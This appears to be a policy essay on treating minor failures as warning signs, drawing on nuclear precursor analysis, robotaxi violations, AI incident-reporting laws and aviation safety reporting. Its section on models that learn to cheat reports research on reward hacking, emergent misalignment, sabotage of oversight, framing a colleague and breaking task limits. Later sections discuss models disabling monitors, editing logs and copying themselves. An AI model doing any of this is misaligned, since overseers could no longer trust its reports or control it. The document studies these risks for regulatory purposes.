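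Here q is the probability that all the remaining safeguards, including luck, fail once the minor event has happened. If a fleet commits 1,000 violations of one kind in a year and q is 1 in 5,000, the formula gives 0.2 serious events a year, or one every five years on average. If the company runs ten times as many trips and nothing else changes, it would average 10,000 violations and 2 serious events a year, even though each trip is as safe as before. At the original size, about four years in five would pass without a serious event, so a first year without one would be poor evidence of safety.

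The formula depends on an accurate estimate of q, and the usual mistake is to treat the safeguards as independent. Suppose a robotaxi drives past a stopped school bus. There is a 1 in 10 chance that a child is crossing, a 1 in 20 chance that the car then fails to brake, and a 1 in 25 chance that the child cannot get out of the way. If these chances are independent, q is 1 in 5,000. But if the car passed the bus because low sun had blinded its cameras, it will probably fail to detect the child as well. If the chance that it fails to brake is therefore 1 in 2, q is 1 in 500, and 1,000 violations a year lead to 2 serious events instead of 0.2. Phone use distorts near-crash data for the same reason.

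The formula also leaves out every serious event that doesn't develop from a minor one. If a fault causes a catastrophe the first time it appears, there are no minor events to count.

### How nuclear regulators estimate the chance

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, without damaging the reactor core. Eighteen months later the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and part of the core melted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then set up its precursor programme. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) puts the chance that the 1977 event would lead to core damage at 1 in 1,000, which is the programme's threshold for a "significant" precursor.

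Plants send in between 100 and 200 event reports in a typical year. Reviewers check each report against a list of criteria, such as a loss of outside power or the failure of a safety system, and discard about 85% of them. For the rest, an analyst can use a computer model of the plant, which contains the chains of failures that could end in core damage and a probability for each failure. The analyst changes the model to match the event, for example by setting a broken pump's probability of failure to 100%, and calculates the probability that the remaining safeguards would also fail and lead to core damage. The calculation allows for repairs the crew could have made in time.

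When a safety device is out of order but nothing happens that would have required it, the analyst calculates how much the chance of core damage rose during the days or months before somebody fixed it. An event generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million. A second analyst checks the work, and the plant's operator has 30 days to comment on any event that qualifies.

In the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), 24 of 165 reports survived the screening and nine proved to be precursors. Inspectors found a tenth precursor that no plant had reported. In one of the ten, a reactor at the South Texas Project lost its outside power in July 2024 and shut down automatically, and its emergency generators and backup water pumps started. The NRC put the chance of core damage, q in the formula above, at 4 in a million.

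How alarming an event looks is a poor guide to whether it counts as a precursor. In March 2024 a transformer at the Waterford plant in Louisiana failed and burned for 41 minutes. The calculated chance of core damage was 6 in a million, below the higher threshold that applies to shutdowns at that plant, so the fire did not count as a precursor. A leak from a failed gasket on an emergency generator at the FitzPatrick plant in New York did count, because the fault had lasted 195 days.

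The number of precursors is also a poor guide to risk, because counting gives each one equal weight. The programme identified 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, and two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk. On average, each of those two carried nearly seventy times as much risk as each of the other 72.

Nuclear analysts can estimate how likely a small failure is to lead to a serious accident because engineers know how a plant's parts depend on each other and have decades of data on how often pumps and generators fail. Most plant models still leave out internal fires or floods, though, so analysts have to judge those separately. A robotaxi company could make a partial estimate by simulating a violation thousands of times with different traffic around the car and counting the collisions. For a chatbot or an agent, the main difficulty is that the outcome depends on what people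 do next, such as whether a lawyer checks a citation.

### Parking tickets and injury crashes

Waymo's record suggests that minor violations don't always foretell harm. Its cars collect thousands of parking tickets a year in San Francisco, but over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo found that they were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). The result depends on which human drivers Waymo treats as comparable, though the benchmark would have to overstate human crashes by more than five times to erase the advantage.

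A large number of parking tickets does not mean that a robotaxi fleet is dangerous, because illegal parking and collisions do not share a cause, as the common-cause condition requires. A robotaxi parks illegally because its software gives more weight to stopping near a waiting passenger than to using a legal space two streets away. It hits somebody because it failed to detect them, predicted their movements wrongly or braked too late.

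The school bus violations shouldn't be dismissed on the same grounds, because an average over 270 million miles mostly reflects ordinary driving and can hide a serious weakness in a rare situation. Suppose that one mile in 10,000 involves a stopped school bus, and that on those miles Waymo's cars are ten times as likely to injure somebody as a human driver is on an average mile. Waymo's overall advantage would fall only from 82% to 81.9%. That change would be too small to notice in the crash statistics, but the violations would clearly reveal the weakness.

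The crash record is also weaker evidence about deaths than about injuries. The United States has a little more than one road death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would have had about three over the same distance. Three deaths are too few for a confident comparison, which is one reason to look for precursors of fatal crashes instead of waiting for the crashes.

### Models that learn to cheat

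The best evidence that small failures by AI systems can accompany serious ones comes from experiments on training. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Sometimes a model finds a way to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model asked to write working code may make its program exit before the tests run, so that no test can fail. By itself, this does little harm beyond producing useless code.

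*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study from June 2025, followed a model from the company's o3-mini family as it learned to cheat on programming tests. The study reports that, as training went on, the model became more likely to deceive about its use of tools and to sabotage oversight. Both behaviors became less common in a comparison model that did not learn to cheat.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a broader study. They told a model about possible cheats, either in its instructions or through invented documents added to its training data, and then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training where the cheats worked. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in tests unrelated to passing code checks. They cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research, and pretended to share their developers' aims. Researchers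 call this spread from a narrow fault to general misconduct "emergent misalignment."

Other researchers have only partly reproduced the result. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four openly available models. The models learned to cheat in most of the set-ups, but the wider misbehaviour varied greatly. It showed up most in a test of whether a model working as a trading assistant would fabricate a violation to frame a colleague. In the test, the model learns that the firm will expand the model's role if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules.

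After training on the invented documents, the smallest model framed the colleague in 65% of trials in one run and 39% in another that differed only in its random starting point. In the same runs, the model gave misaligned answers at most 7.5% of the time on two sets of general questions about its values and aims. Two of the four models never learned to cheat from the documents alone. In another version that combined documents with hints, the largest model cheated but scored better on the misalignment tests than before. After training on a much wider range of programming tasks that allowed cheating, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B cheated often but showed almost no other misbehaviour.

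Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a more consistent effect in the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3. They used 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so that an honest solution would usually fail. In runs where the model learned to cheat, misbehaviour on other tests rose at about the time the cheating began, with no such rise in runs where it never learned to cheat.

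They also tried telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case. The model still learned to cheat, but its misbehaviour elsewhere stayed about as low as in models that never cheated. Cheating's value as a warning sign therefore depended on whether the model had permission. This suggests that breaking a rule, rather than the trick itself, linked the cheating to the graver misconduct. But Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from this kind of permission in their models, so the explanation is not settled.

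In a later experiment, Jose and Stastny first trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as compatible with good behaviour. When asked, the model approved of cheating, but after it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than models that had never seen the documents. What a model says about a minor violation may therefore be a poor guide to what the violation implies about its other behaviour.

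Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, studied something closer to an agent going outside its assigned task. Shen gave a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, jobs with an explicit limit, such as a maximum number of calls to an outside service. The model could always finish the job within the limit, but breaking the limit earned a higher score. Training on the score alone made the model do more real work and also break the limit more often. In one experiment, only a quarter of the training tasks rewarded a violation, yet by the end of training the model broke the limit in a way that raised its score in 97.9% of attempts on the service-call task. The trained model also committed violations on tasks where the untrained model had shown none.

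A simple penalty for any violation during training reduced the problem. On 32 new tasks whose requirements changed along the way, the model trained with the penalty finished without a violation 89.1% of the time, compared with 53.1% for the model trained without it. Both models completed all the work, so measuring only output would not have revealed the difference.

These experiments show that cheating and more serious misconduct can share a cause in training, which is reason enough to investigate cheating. But they don't give a usable value of q, because the researchers set up the training to reward cheating, often until the model cheated almost every time, and then tested for serious misconduct in invented scenarios. Released models differ widely in how often they cheat, but the one that cheats most isn't necessarily the most likely to frame a colleague. Still, if a new version of a model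 cheats noticeably more than the last one, its developer has good reason to test it for worse behaviour before release.

### Sorting informative failures from uninformative ones

An investigator can sort minor failures by replaying them, in a simulator or on paper, keeping the system's behaviour fixed and changing the surroundings. If a robotaxi passes a stopped school bus on an empty street, the investigator can add a child at the kerb. That one ordinary change could make the violation fatal, so the event is informative. If the car parks in a street-cleaning zone, it is hard to think of a change that would cause a serious injury without several further failures. The city can fine the company and end the investigation, unless the same fault also makes cars stop in front of fire stations.

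The next step is to list what else would have to go wrong for a serious failure to occur, leaving out any safeguard that the original fault would also disable. If a chatbot invents a legal case, a lawyer who checks every citation in a legal database is an independent safeguard, but a second chatbot built on the same model may not be, because it could accept the same plausible invention.

Even when nobody knows q, the probability that the remaining safeguards fail after a violation, the formula can be used to find the highest acceptable value. Suppose a violation happens 1,000 times a year and the authority would accept one serious event of that kind in 50 years. The remaining safeguards can then fail no more than once in 50,000 violations. An engineer who can't estimate q can often still judge whether the safeguards are close to that reliable. If the company plans to grow tenfold and violations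 grow with it, the safeguards can fail no more than once in 500,000 violations.

Agents need a different kind of replay, because a developer cannot tell from the act alone whether the agent would also break an explicit limit. Shen's experiments used pairs of tasks that were identical except for what the agent had permission to do. After an agent opens a file outside its task, a developer can make a similar comparison by rerunning the task many times with an explicit instruction to leave that file alone. If the agent then leaves it alone, the original instructions were probably unclear, and better instructions may be enough. If it still opens the file, it might also ignore more important limits, such as a ban on sending data outside the company. The developer can make this comparison only if the log shows the agent's instructions, permissions and subsequent actions.

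## Deciding which events must be reported

The logs that show whether an agent ignored a limit normally stay with its developer. An authority learns of a failure only if an outsider notices it or a rule requires the developer to report it, and any such rule needs a threshold for reporting.

A high reporting threshold would leave out most driverless-car crashes in the United States. NHTSA has required companies to report these crashes since 2021. The California State Assembly's briefing for legislators, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), puts the total reported at more than 2,000. Of these, 218 involved injuries, seven of them serious, and two people died. If companies had reported only deaths and serious injuries, NHTSA would have received about nine reports in five years.

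Minor crashes can reveal faults that would otherwise go unnoticed. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. NHTSA found that the software had probably mistaken a harmless rounding discrepancy for an error in the car's position. The software shut itself down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. Pony.ai corrected the code and recalled the three affected cars.

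### Thresholds in AI laws

Most laws on AI models require a report only after serious harm. The table gives the main rules, with the deadline for a first report.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Do harmless events count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73, for high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most others | National regulator | Only some breaches of rights |
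| EU code of practice, for the most capable general-purpose models | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days; 5 for a cybersecurity breach | The EU's AI Office | Some security breaches |
| California's SB 53 | Injury or death from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control; catastrophic harm; some deception by a model | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | State Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | Only the deception |
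| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same events as SB 53 | 72 hours | Office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Only the deception |
| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | The provider finds illegal content | No fixed number of days | The relevant authorities | Yes |

Illinois has a law, SB 315, that is similar to California's and New York's and also takes effect in January 2027. New York originally planned a much higher threshold. Sidhu and colleagues note that an earlier version of its RAISE Act tied safety incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or a billion dollars in damage.

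China's rules show that a low reporting threshold does not necessarily improve safety. A provider that finds illegal content must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities, whether or not the content hurt anyone. Illegal content includes political speech that the government forbids, so many of these reports may reveal little about whether a model is dangerous. A separate Chinese regulation on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, sets thresholds by size, such as a leak of personal data on more than a million people. Most network operators must report an incident that large within four hours.

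Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Article 73 is in a different chapter from the rules that Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists as postponed, but it applies only to systems that those rules classify as high-risk, so it probably has little practical effect until those dates.

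Official guidance on Article 73 still appears to be a draft. According to Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance*, the draft's examples of a malfunction include misclassifications, large drops in accuracy and downtime. A company has to report these seemingly low-severity failures only if they lead, directly or indirectly, to one of the listed harms. If a hospital system misread a scan but a doctor caught the error in time, the company would not have to report it.

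Providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, are covered by separate rules. Those with the most capable models must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and the code of practice sets fixed deadlines for the companies that sign it. The European Commission's draft guidance, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), explicitly excludes this duty. The July 2026 changes also made the AI Office the supervisor of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and the office will receive serious incident reports under its new powers, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

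None of these laws requires a company to report an ordinary invented citation, unless China's rules treat it as illegal content, which is unlikely. If an agent opens a payroll file, European data protection law might require the employer to report a data breach, but the report might not mention that an AI agent was responsible.

There are not yet official figures to judge how well the thresholds work. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized summary each year starting in January 2027, and neither it nor the AI Office appears to have released a count of the reports it received in 2026. Most governments have less in place. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

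### Deception without harm

Of the provisions in California's SB 53, the deception clause comes closest to requiring reports of precursors. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

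If a model working inside its developer's company disables a monitoring program and edits the log to hide this, the developer may have to report it even if the model did no damage. The clause does not apply if the same model lies to a customer about opening a payroll file, because the model deceived the customer and not the developer.

The exception for tests protects developers who look hard for deception, since otherwise the most careful company would have the most to report. But it also means that deception can go unreported in the setting where it is easiest to find. The exception may not cover a model that hides its cheating during ordinary training, though the developer could still argue that a falsified code test does not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. But in the cheating experiments described earlier, such minor deception sometimes accompanied sabotage.

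Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tested a set of reporting criteria on ten AI incidents and variations of them. They criticize the EU and California laws for requiring a report, in most cases, only once harm is confirmed, because a developer may see the dangerous event but not what follows. For example, if a model helps someone design a biological weapon, the developer has the conversation in its logs but may never learn what the person did with the answer. Similarly, a developer may know that its model weights were stolen but not how they were used, yet California's SB 53 requires a report of the theft only if harm follows.

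International health rules avoid this problem with a short list of diseases, including smallpox, that governments must report even if there is only one case. A similar list for AI could include stolen weights, a model that copies itself outside its developer's systems, and any attempt to disable monitoring. The list would have to be short and specific. An engineer can usually tell from a log whether a model turned off its monitor, but a criterion such as "materially increased catastrophic risk" leaves the judgement to a company that would rather not file a report.

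These laws can also miss small harms that add up. Gomez and colleagues cite the wave of deepfakes from xAI's chatbot Grok, which at its peak produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. Each image might fall below the threshold for a serious incident, even though the total was clearly serious. The EU's banking rules address this by requiring banks to combine computer failures that have the same root cause. The rules also set measurable thresholds, such as more than 100,000 clients affected or a failure lasting more than 24 hours.

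Somebody must record small failures before anyone can combine them. An authority that receives only serious incidents can't combine the minor ones, so the company itself has to notice that they share a cause and decide that together they now count as serious.

### California's reports on driverless cars

On April 28, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules that set a much lower reporting threshold for driverless cars. The DMV issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment, which includes commercial robotaxi services. The DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes which permit holders must file each report.

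| Report | What counts | Testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | Speed falls by at least 3 metres per second, with deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | Monthly | Not required |
| System failure | A person takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably | Monthly, if there is a test driver | Quarterly, for cars that rely on a person to take over |
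| Immobilized vehicle | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue until somebody retrieves or drives it | Monthly, if there is no test driver | Quarterly |
| Miles driven | All miles | Monthly | Quarterly |

Companies must also report collisions regardless of which permit they hold. Previously, California's crash-reporting rule covered only cars on testing permits. When a local news site, The Frisc, asked about two cases of Waymo cars hitting animals, the DMV replied that Waymo had not been required to file a crash report.

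The hard-braking threshold is a drop of about 7 mph, which takes 0.6 seconds at a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared. Hard braking is usually harmless if nothing is close behind, but rear-end collisions made up 58% of the driverless-car crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022. NHTSA investigated Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, over complaints of inappropriate hard braking, and closed the case in 2024 after a software recall.

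Hard braking is a good trigger because the car can measure it, and nobody has to decide whether the software was at fault. Each report must include the location, the drop in speed and the type of object the car detected, so that an analyst can distinguish a stop for a running child from a stop for a plastic bag. Repeated stops for plastic bags suggest that the software misclassifies them.

The rule has two weaknesses. A company could reduce its count by making its cars brake a little more gently, even when they should brake hard. Companies also don't have to report hard braking in commercial service, where most of the driving takes place. By September 2025, Waymo was carrying passengers on more than a million trips a month in California. The DMV will therefore learn more about hard braking in small test fleets than in the state's largest robotaxi service.

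Immobilized cars had become common, but the DMV knew of them only from social media and the news. A report must now include the speed limit, how many minutes the car stood still, what the company tried before somebody moved it, and whether other cars from the same company stopped at the same time. It must also show whether the car stopped on rail tracks, blocked an emergency vehicle or interfered with an emergency scene.

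Even this definition can miss a large failure. When a power cut disabled San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to have cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. But according to the Assembly briefing, the cars eventually completed their trips and returned to their depot. A car that blocks a junction for ten minutes and then drives off by itself didn't need anyone to retrieve or drive it, so many of the stops would probably not count as immobilizations. A time-based trigger, such as any stop of two minutes or more in a traffic lane that normal traffic doesn't explain, would include these stops.

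The new reports replace reports of "disengagements", in which a test driver took control for safety or the self-driving system failed. Kyle Vogt, then a senior executive at Cruise, argued in a 2020 post called *The Disengagement Myth* that these counts were a poor way to compare companies. A company that tested on difficult streets with cautious drivers would have more disengagements than one that tested on empty roads, even if its software was better. The new definitions leave less to the test driver's judgement, but they also exclude one type of precursor. If a driver takes over from a working system that is about to make a mistake, the event is no longer reported unless the car also brakes hard or hits something.

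### Notices from the police

The monthly and quarterly reports come from the companies. Since July 1, 2026, California's police have been able to start a report themselves by issuing a notice of noncompliance when they see a driverless car apparently break a traffic law. The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. The officer may tell the company's remote operator that a notice is coming. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves it in the car with the registration papers or hands it to a company representative at the scene. Otherwise, the officer sends it to the company's address.
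2. The company has 72 hours after receiving the notice to forward it to the DMV. If the officer saw a danger of injury to others and marked the notice for priority review, the company has 24 hours.
3. The DMV reviews the incident, investigates if necessary and decides what the company must correct, if anything, as a spokesman told the Miami Herald. It can ask for video and for data on the car's speed, braking and steering.

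The notice carries no set penalty, although some headlines called it a ticket. The DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke the permit of a company that fails to forward a notice on time. The new rules also let the DMV limit a company's fleet, area or hours when public safety requires it. Previously, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. The DMV has since banned Waymo from the state's freeways (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*).

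This notice is better than a fine for learning from violations. It records the alleged violation, the car's licence plate, the time and place, and confirmation that the self-driving system was on. It goes to the authority that controls the company's permit, which can compare a violation in Los Angeles with a similar one in San Francisco. An officer can also report a violation without finding a driver to charge.

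However, the company suspected of the violation is responsible for forwarding the notice to its regulator, the DMV. Police do not have to send the DMV a copy, and the Assembly briefing found no clear way for them to check that the company had forwarded it. If a notice goes missing, the DMV may never know it existed. Having police send a duplicate directly to the DMV would solve this with little extra work.

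The DMV does not appear to have published the number of notices issued so far, so nobody outside the department can tell whether police use them routinely or hardly at all. The number could be low even if the cars often break the law, because an officer on the way to an emergency has little reason to stop and fill in a form that imposes no fine. The notices probably also miss most parking violations, since civilian parking officers, not police, write most of San Francisco's parking tickets. The state's safety regulator may therefore never see thousands of tickets that are in the city's payment records.

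### The federal crash order

While California lowered its threshold, the federal government raised part of its own. NHTSA's Standing General Order, which created the crash reports, covers both driverless cars and cars with driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 gave companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. For less serious crashes of driverless cars, it required a report only if the property damage was likely to exceed $1,000. It also stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes in which the most serious outcome was a car being towed.

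NHTSA presented the changes as a way to remove unnecessary and duplicative reports. The longer deadline may well improve the reports that remain, since a day after a crash a company often knows little more than that it happened. The $1,000 threshold is harder to defend for software. Waymo's 2025 recall of 1,212 vehicles concerned low-speed collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers, none of which injured anyone. A car that bumps into a chain strung across a car park may do almost no damage, but the collision is evidence that the car can fail to avoid chains, and the same failure could seriously injure someone elsewhere.

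California uses the June 2025 federal definitions for its own collision reports, so it has the same gap. But companies would have to keep filing in California even if NHTSA abolished its order. The federal order applies only to crashes, so it doesn't cover a car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

### Single reports and bulk summaries

An authority that wants to know about minor events must also decide whether to collect reports of them individually or in batches. An individual report can describe what happened and arrive quickly, but it takes time to write. If Waymo had needed an hour to write up each of its 1,593 stops during the power cut, one employee would have spent about forty weeks on the work. A spreadsheet with one row per stop would have taken far less time, because the cars already record most of the facts.

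Bulk reports can hide a danger, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) learned. From the late 1990s, it allowed some medical device makers to report certain well-known malfunctions and injuries in periodic summaries, which did not appear in the public database that doctors and researchers searched. One of the devices was the surgical stapler, which cuts tissue and seals it with rows of staples. If it fails, the patient can bleed or develop a dangerous leak.

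In March 2019 Christina Jewett reported for Kaiser Health News that the public database listed 84 injuries or malfunctions involving staplers in 2016. The FDA received nearly 10,000 reports of stapler malfunctions through the summaries in 2016. A surgeon checking the database to see whether stapler jams were rare would have seen less than 1% of the reports. The FDA ended the programme in 2019, released the old data, and later put staplers for internal use under stricter regulation.

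The FDA did receive the summaries, so bulk filing alone does not explain the failure. Secrecy kept the people who used the staplers from learning how often they failed, and a reporting practice meant for well-understood problems allowed a large number of failures to seem routine. A newer FDA programme, begun in 2018, addresses part of this by publishing the summaries, requiring an individual report for each death or serious injury, and generally excluding new types of device for their first two years.

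California's rules repeat one of the old weaknesses. Makers of privately owned driverless cars will have to report immobilizations and system failures, but may leave out the date, time, location and vehicle identification number. This protects the owner's privacy, but an analyst could not tell whether twenty cars stopped at the same junction or on the same afternoon. Reporting the month and the nearest town would preserve some of the pattern without identifying anybody. The quarterly deadline is also slow, since the DMV might not learn until December 31 about a car that stopped on October 1.

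Bulk summaries are the only practical choice for most chatbot failures. If a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day and invents a source in one out of 10,000, it does so 10,000 times a day. A useful summary would give the number of conversations examined, the number of failures of each type, the model version and the detection method, along with a random sample of cases with personal details removed. Without the sample, readers could not tell from the totals if, for example, half of the invented sources were drug studies.

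Companies already produce some figures of this kind. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. They also cite a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, which found a severe potential for "disempowerment" in fewer than one in 1,000. The two figures aren't comparable because the companies measured different things. An authority would have to define the categories before it could add up reports or compare companies.

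The principle behind the FDA's two-year rule for new devices could apply to types of AI failure rather than to models, since companies replace many models within months. A developer would report the first few cases of a new type of failure individually, with logs, and move to summaries once it had explained the cause. It would resume individual reports if the rate jumped after an update.

### The case for a high threshold

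Companies have reasonable objections to reporting every minor event. Each report takes time that engineers might otherwise spend fixing the fault. A regulator with a small staff can overlook an urgent report among thousands of trivial ones. Raw counts also mislead the public, because the largest operator usually has the most reports, and the company that looks hardest for failures can appear the most dangerous. California accounts for 1,352 of the driverless crashes reported to NHTSA and Arizona for 435, but comparing the safety of the two states' cars also requires knowing how many miles they drove.

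Reporting takes the most work when a person has to investigate and describe each event, so the objection about burden is weak where software can fill in the form. Noise is also a problem, but other regulators manage it. Nuclear reviewers, for example, discard most event reports and still find precursors among the rest. That takes trained staff, and it works partly because plants send so few reports. An authority that collected millions of chatbot failures would need software to sort them, and the software could miss the unusual case that matters most.

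Publishing miles driven beside each event count would best address the complaint about misleading comparisons, because readers could then calculate a rate. California now requires every permit holder to report those miles. A company that searches harder for events than its rivals would still be at a disadvantage, unless the reports also described how it searched.

A threshold that is too low is easier to correct than one that is too high. If hard-braking reports prove useless after two years, the DMV can stop collecting them, having wasted some effort. If it never asks for them, it can study the months before a crash only from whatever logs the companies kept. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends mechanisms for changing thresholds as technology develops, and for replacing the measure itself if necessary. A sensible rule for a new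 technology would start with low thresholds for a few event types and set a date for reviewing each one.

Reporting on AI agents needs a trigger like hard braking, which a machine can detect without anyone admitting fault. Good candidates include an attempt to use a password that was not part of the task, an action blocked by a permission system, an emergency stop by a user, and a deletion that somebody had to reverse. Some of these events will be harmless or even correct, just as hard braking often is. A monthly count of each type of event, divided by the number of tasks, would still give an authority far more information than current AI laws require. But almost every report would depend on a developer, its customers or their employees being willing to disclose the failure.

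## Protecting those who report their own mistakes

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its way into Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet too early. Six weeks before, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that this airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

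The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, wanted to hear about such near misses from the people involved. But a pilot who admitted descending too early would be confessing to the agency that could suspend his licence. The FAA recognized that its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting" the programme, as quoted in Wiles's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. It therefore asked NASA, which does aviation research but cannot punish pilots, to run the programme. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. The FAA still pays for it, according to NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*.

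### From a pilot's report to an alert

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and NASA's own account describe what happens to a report:

1. A pilot, mechanic, flight attendant, air traffic controller or anybody else describes an event or a hazard on a form and sends it to NASA.
2. NASA screens the form. It passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes. These reports keep their names.
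3. For all other reports, an analyst can contact the reporter with questions, using a strip on the form that contains the reporter's details. NASA then stamps the strip with the time and returns it as a receipt, without keeping a copy.
4. The analyst deletes anything else that could identify the reporter or the people named in the report.
5. If the report describes a hazard that needs correcting, NASA sends an alert to an organization with the authority to act. It also puts the most useful reports in a public database and prints extracts in a monthly newsletter.

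The third step gives NASA some of the benefits of both named and anonymous reports. An analyst can ask the reporter about a confusing account while the strip is still attached, but once NASA has returned the strip, it has no name on file that anyone could demand. The FAA says that NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

The FAA also promises not to ask for the reports or use them to punish anybody, except in cases of crime or accident. It can still act on what it learns elsewhere. If a controller sees an aircraft at the wrong height and tells the FAA, the agency can investigate and find that the pilot broke a rule. The pilot can then produce the receipt, and the FAA will waive the fine or suspension if four conditions hold:

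- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot is unqualified.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the day when he or she knew or should have known about it.

This protection is narrower than the word "immunity" suggests. The finding of a violation can stand, and it would then disqualify the pilot from another waiver for five years. The first condition can also exclude conduct that wasn't deliberate. According to the law firm Shackelford, the NTSB upheld a ruling that a pilot's conduct was neither deliberate nor inadvertent, so the waiver did not apply. A pilot who was careless therefore can't be sure of getting the waiver.

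### What the reports have achieved

ASRS now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. In February 2026, a slower month, it received 8,846 reports, 53% of them from airline and air-taxi pilots and only 3% from mechanics. NASA issued 36 alerts that month, 13 of them about airport facilities or procedures. Since 1976 it has issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports.

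NASA also credits the reports with contributing to several changes in how crews work. One is the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical parts of a flight. Another is the renaming of the "pilot not flying" to the "pilot monitoring", a reminder that the second pilot also has a job to do.

NASA calls the number of crashes ASRS has prevented "unknowable". Flying became much safer over those fifty years, but airlines also acquired better engines, warning systems and simulators, and no one can observe how safe flying in the United States would have become without ASRS. The number of reports doesn't settle the question either. If pilots send in twice as many reports of runway errors, they may be making more errors, or more of them may have heard about the waiver.

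There is good evidence that ASRS delivers warnings to people who can act on them. The claim that these warnings prevent crashes rests on cases like TWA 514, where the crew had not received a warning about the same error at the same mountain. The case is persuasive, though the crew could still have misunderstood the clearance if they had read the warning.

### How much leniency to offer

An authority doesn't have to waive the whole penalty to get people to confess. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added confession to Becker's model of fines, in which an offender compares the gain from a violation with the expected penalty, p × F. In their version, an offender who confesses pays a smaller amount, r, with certainty. An offender who keeps quiet pays the full fine F if the authority finds out, which happens with probability p. Confessing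 is worthwhile if

r ≤ p × F

If one violation in ten is discovered (p = 0.1) and the fine is $50,000, a company will report as long as it has to pay no more than $5,000 for a violation it reports.

The discount does not have to weaken deterrence. A company breaks the rule if its gain exceeds the cost of confessing or the cost of keeping quiet, whichever is lower. When r is $5,000, both options cost $5,000 on average, so the same companies break the rule as before the discount.

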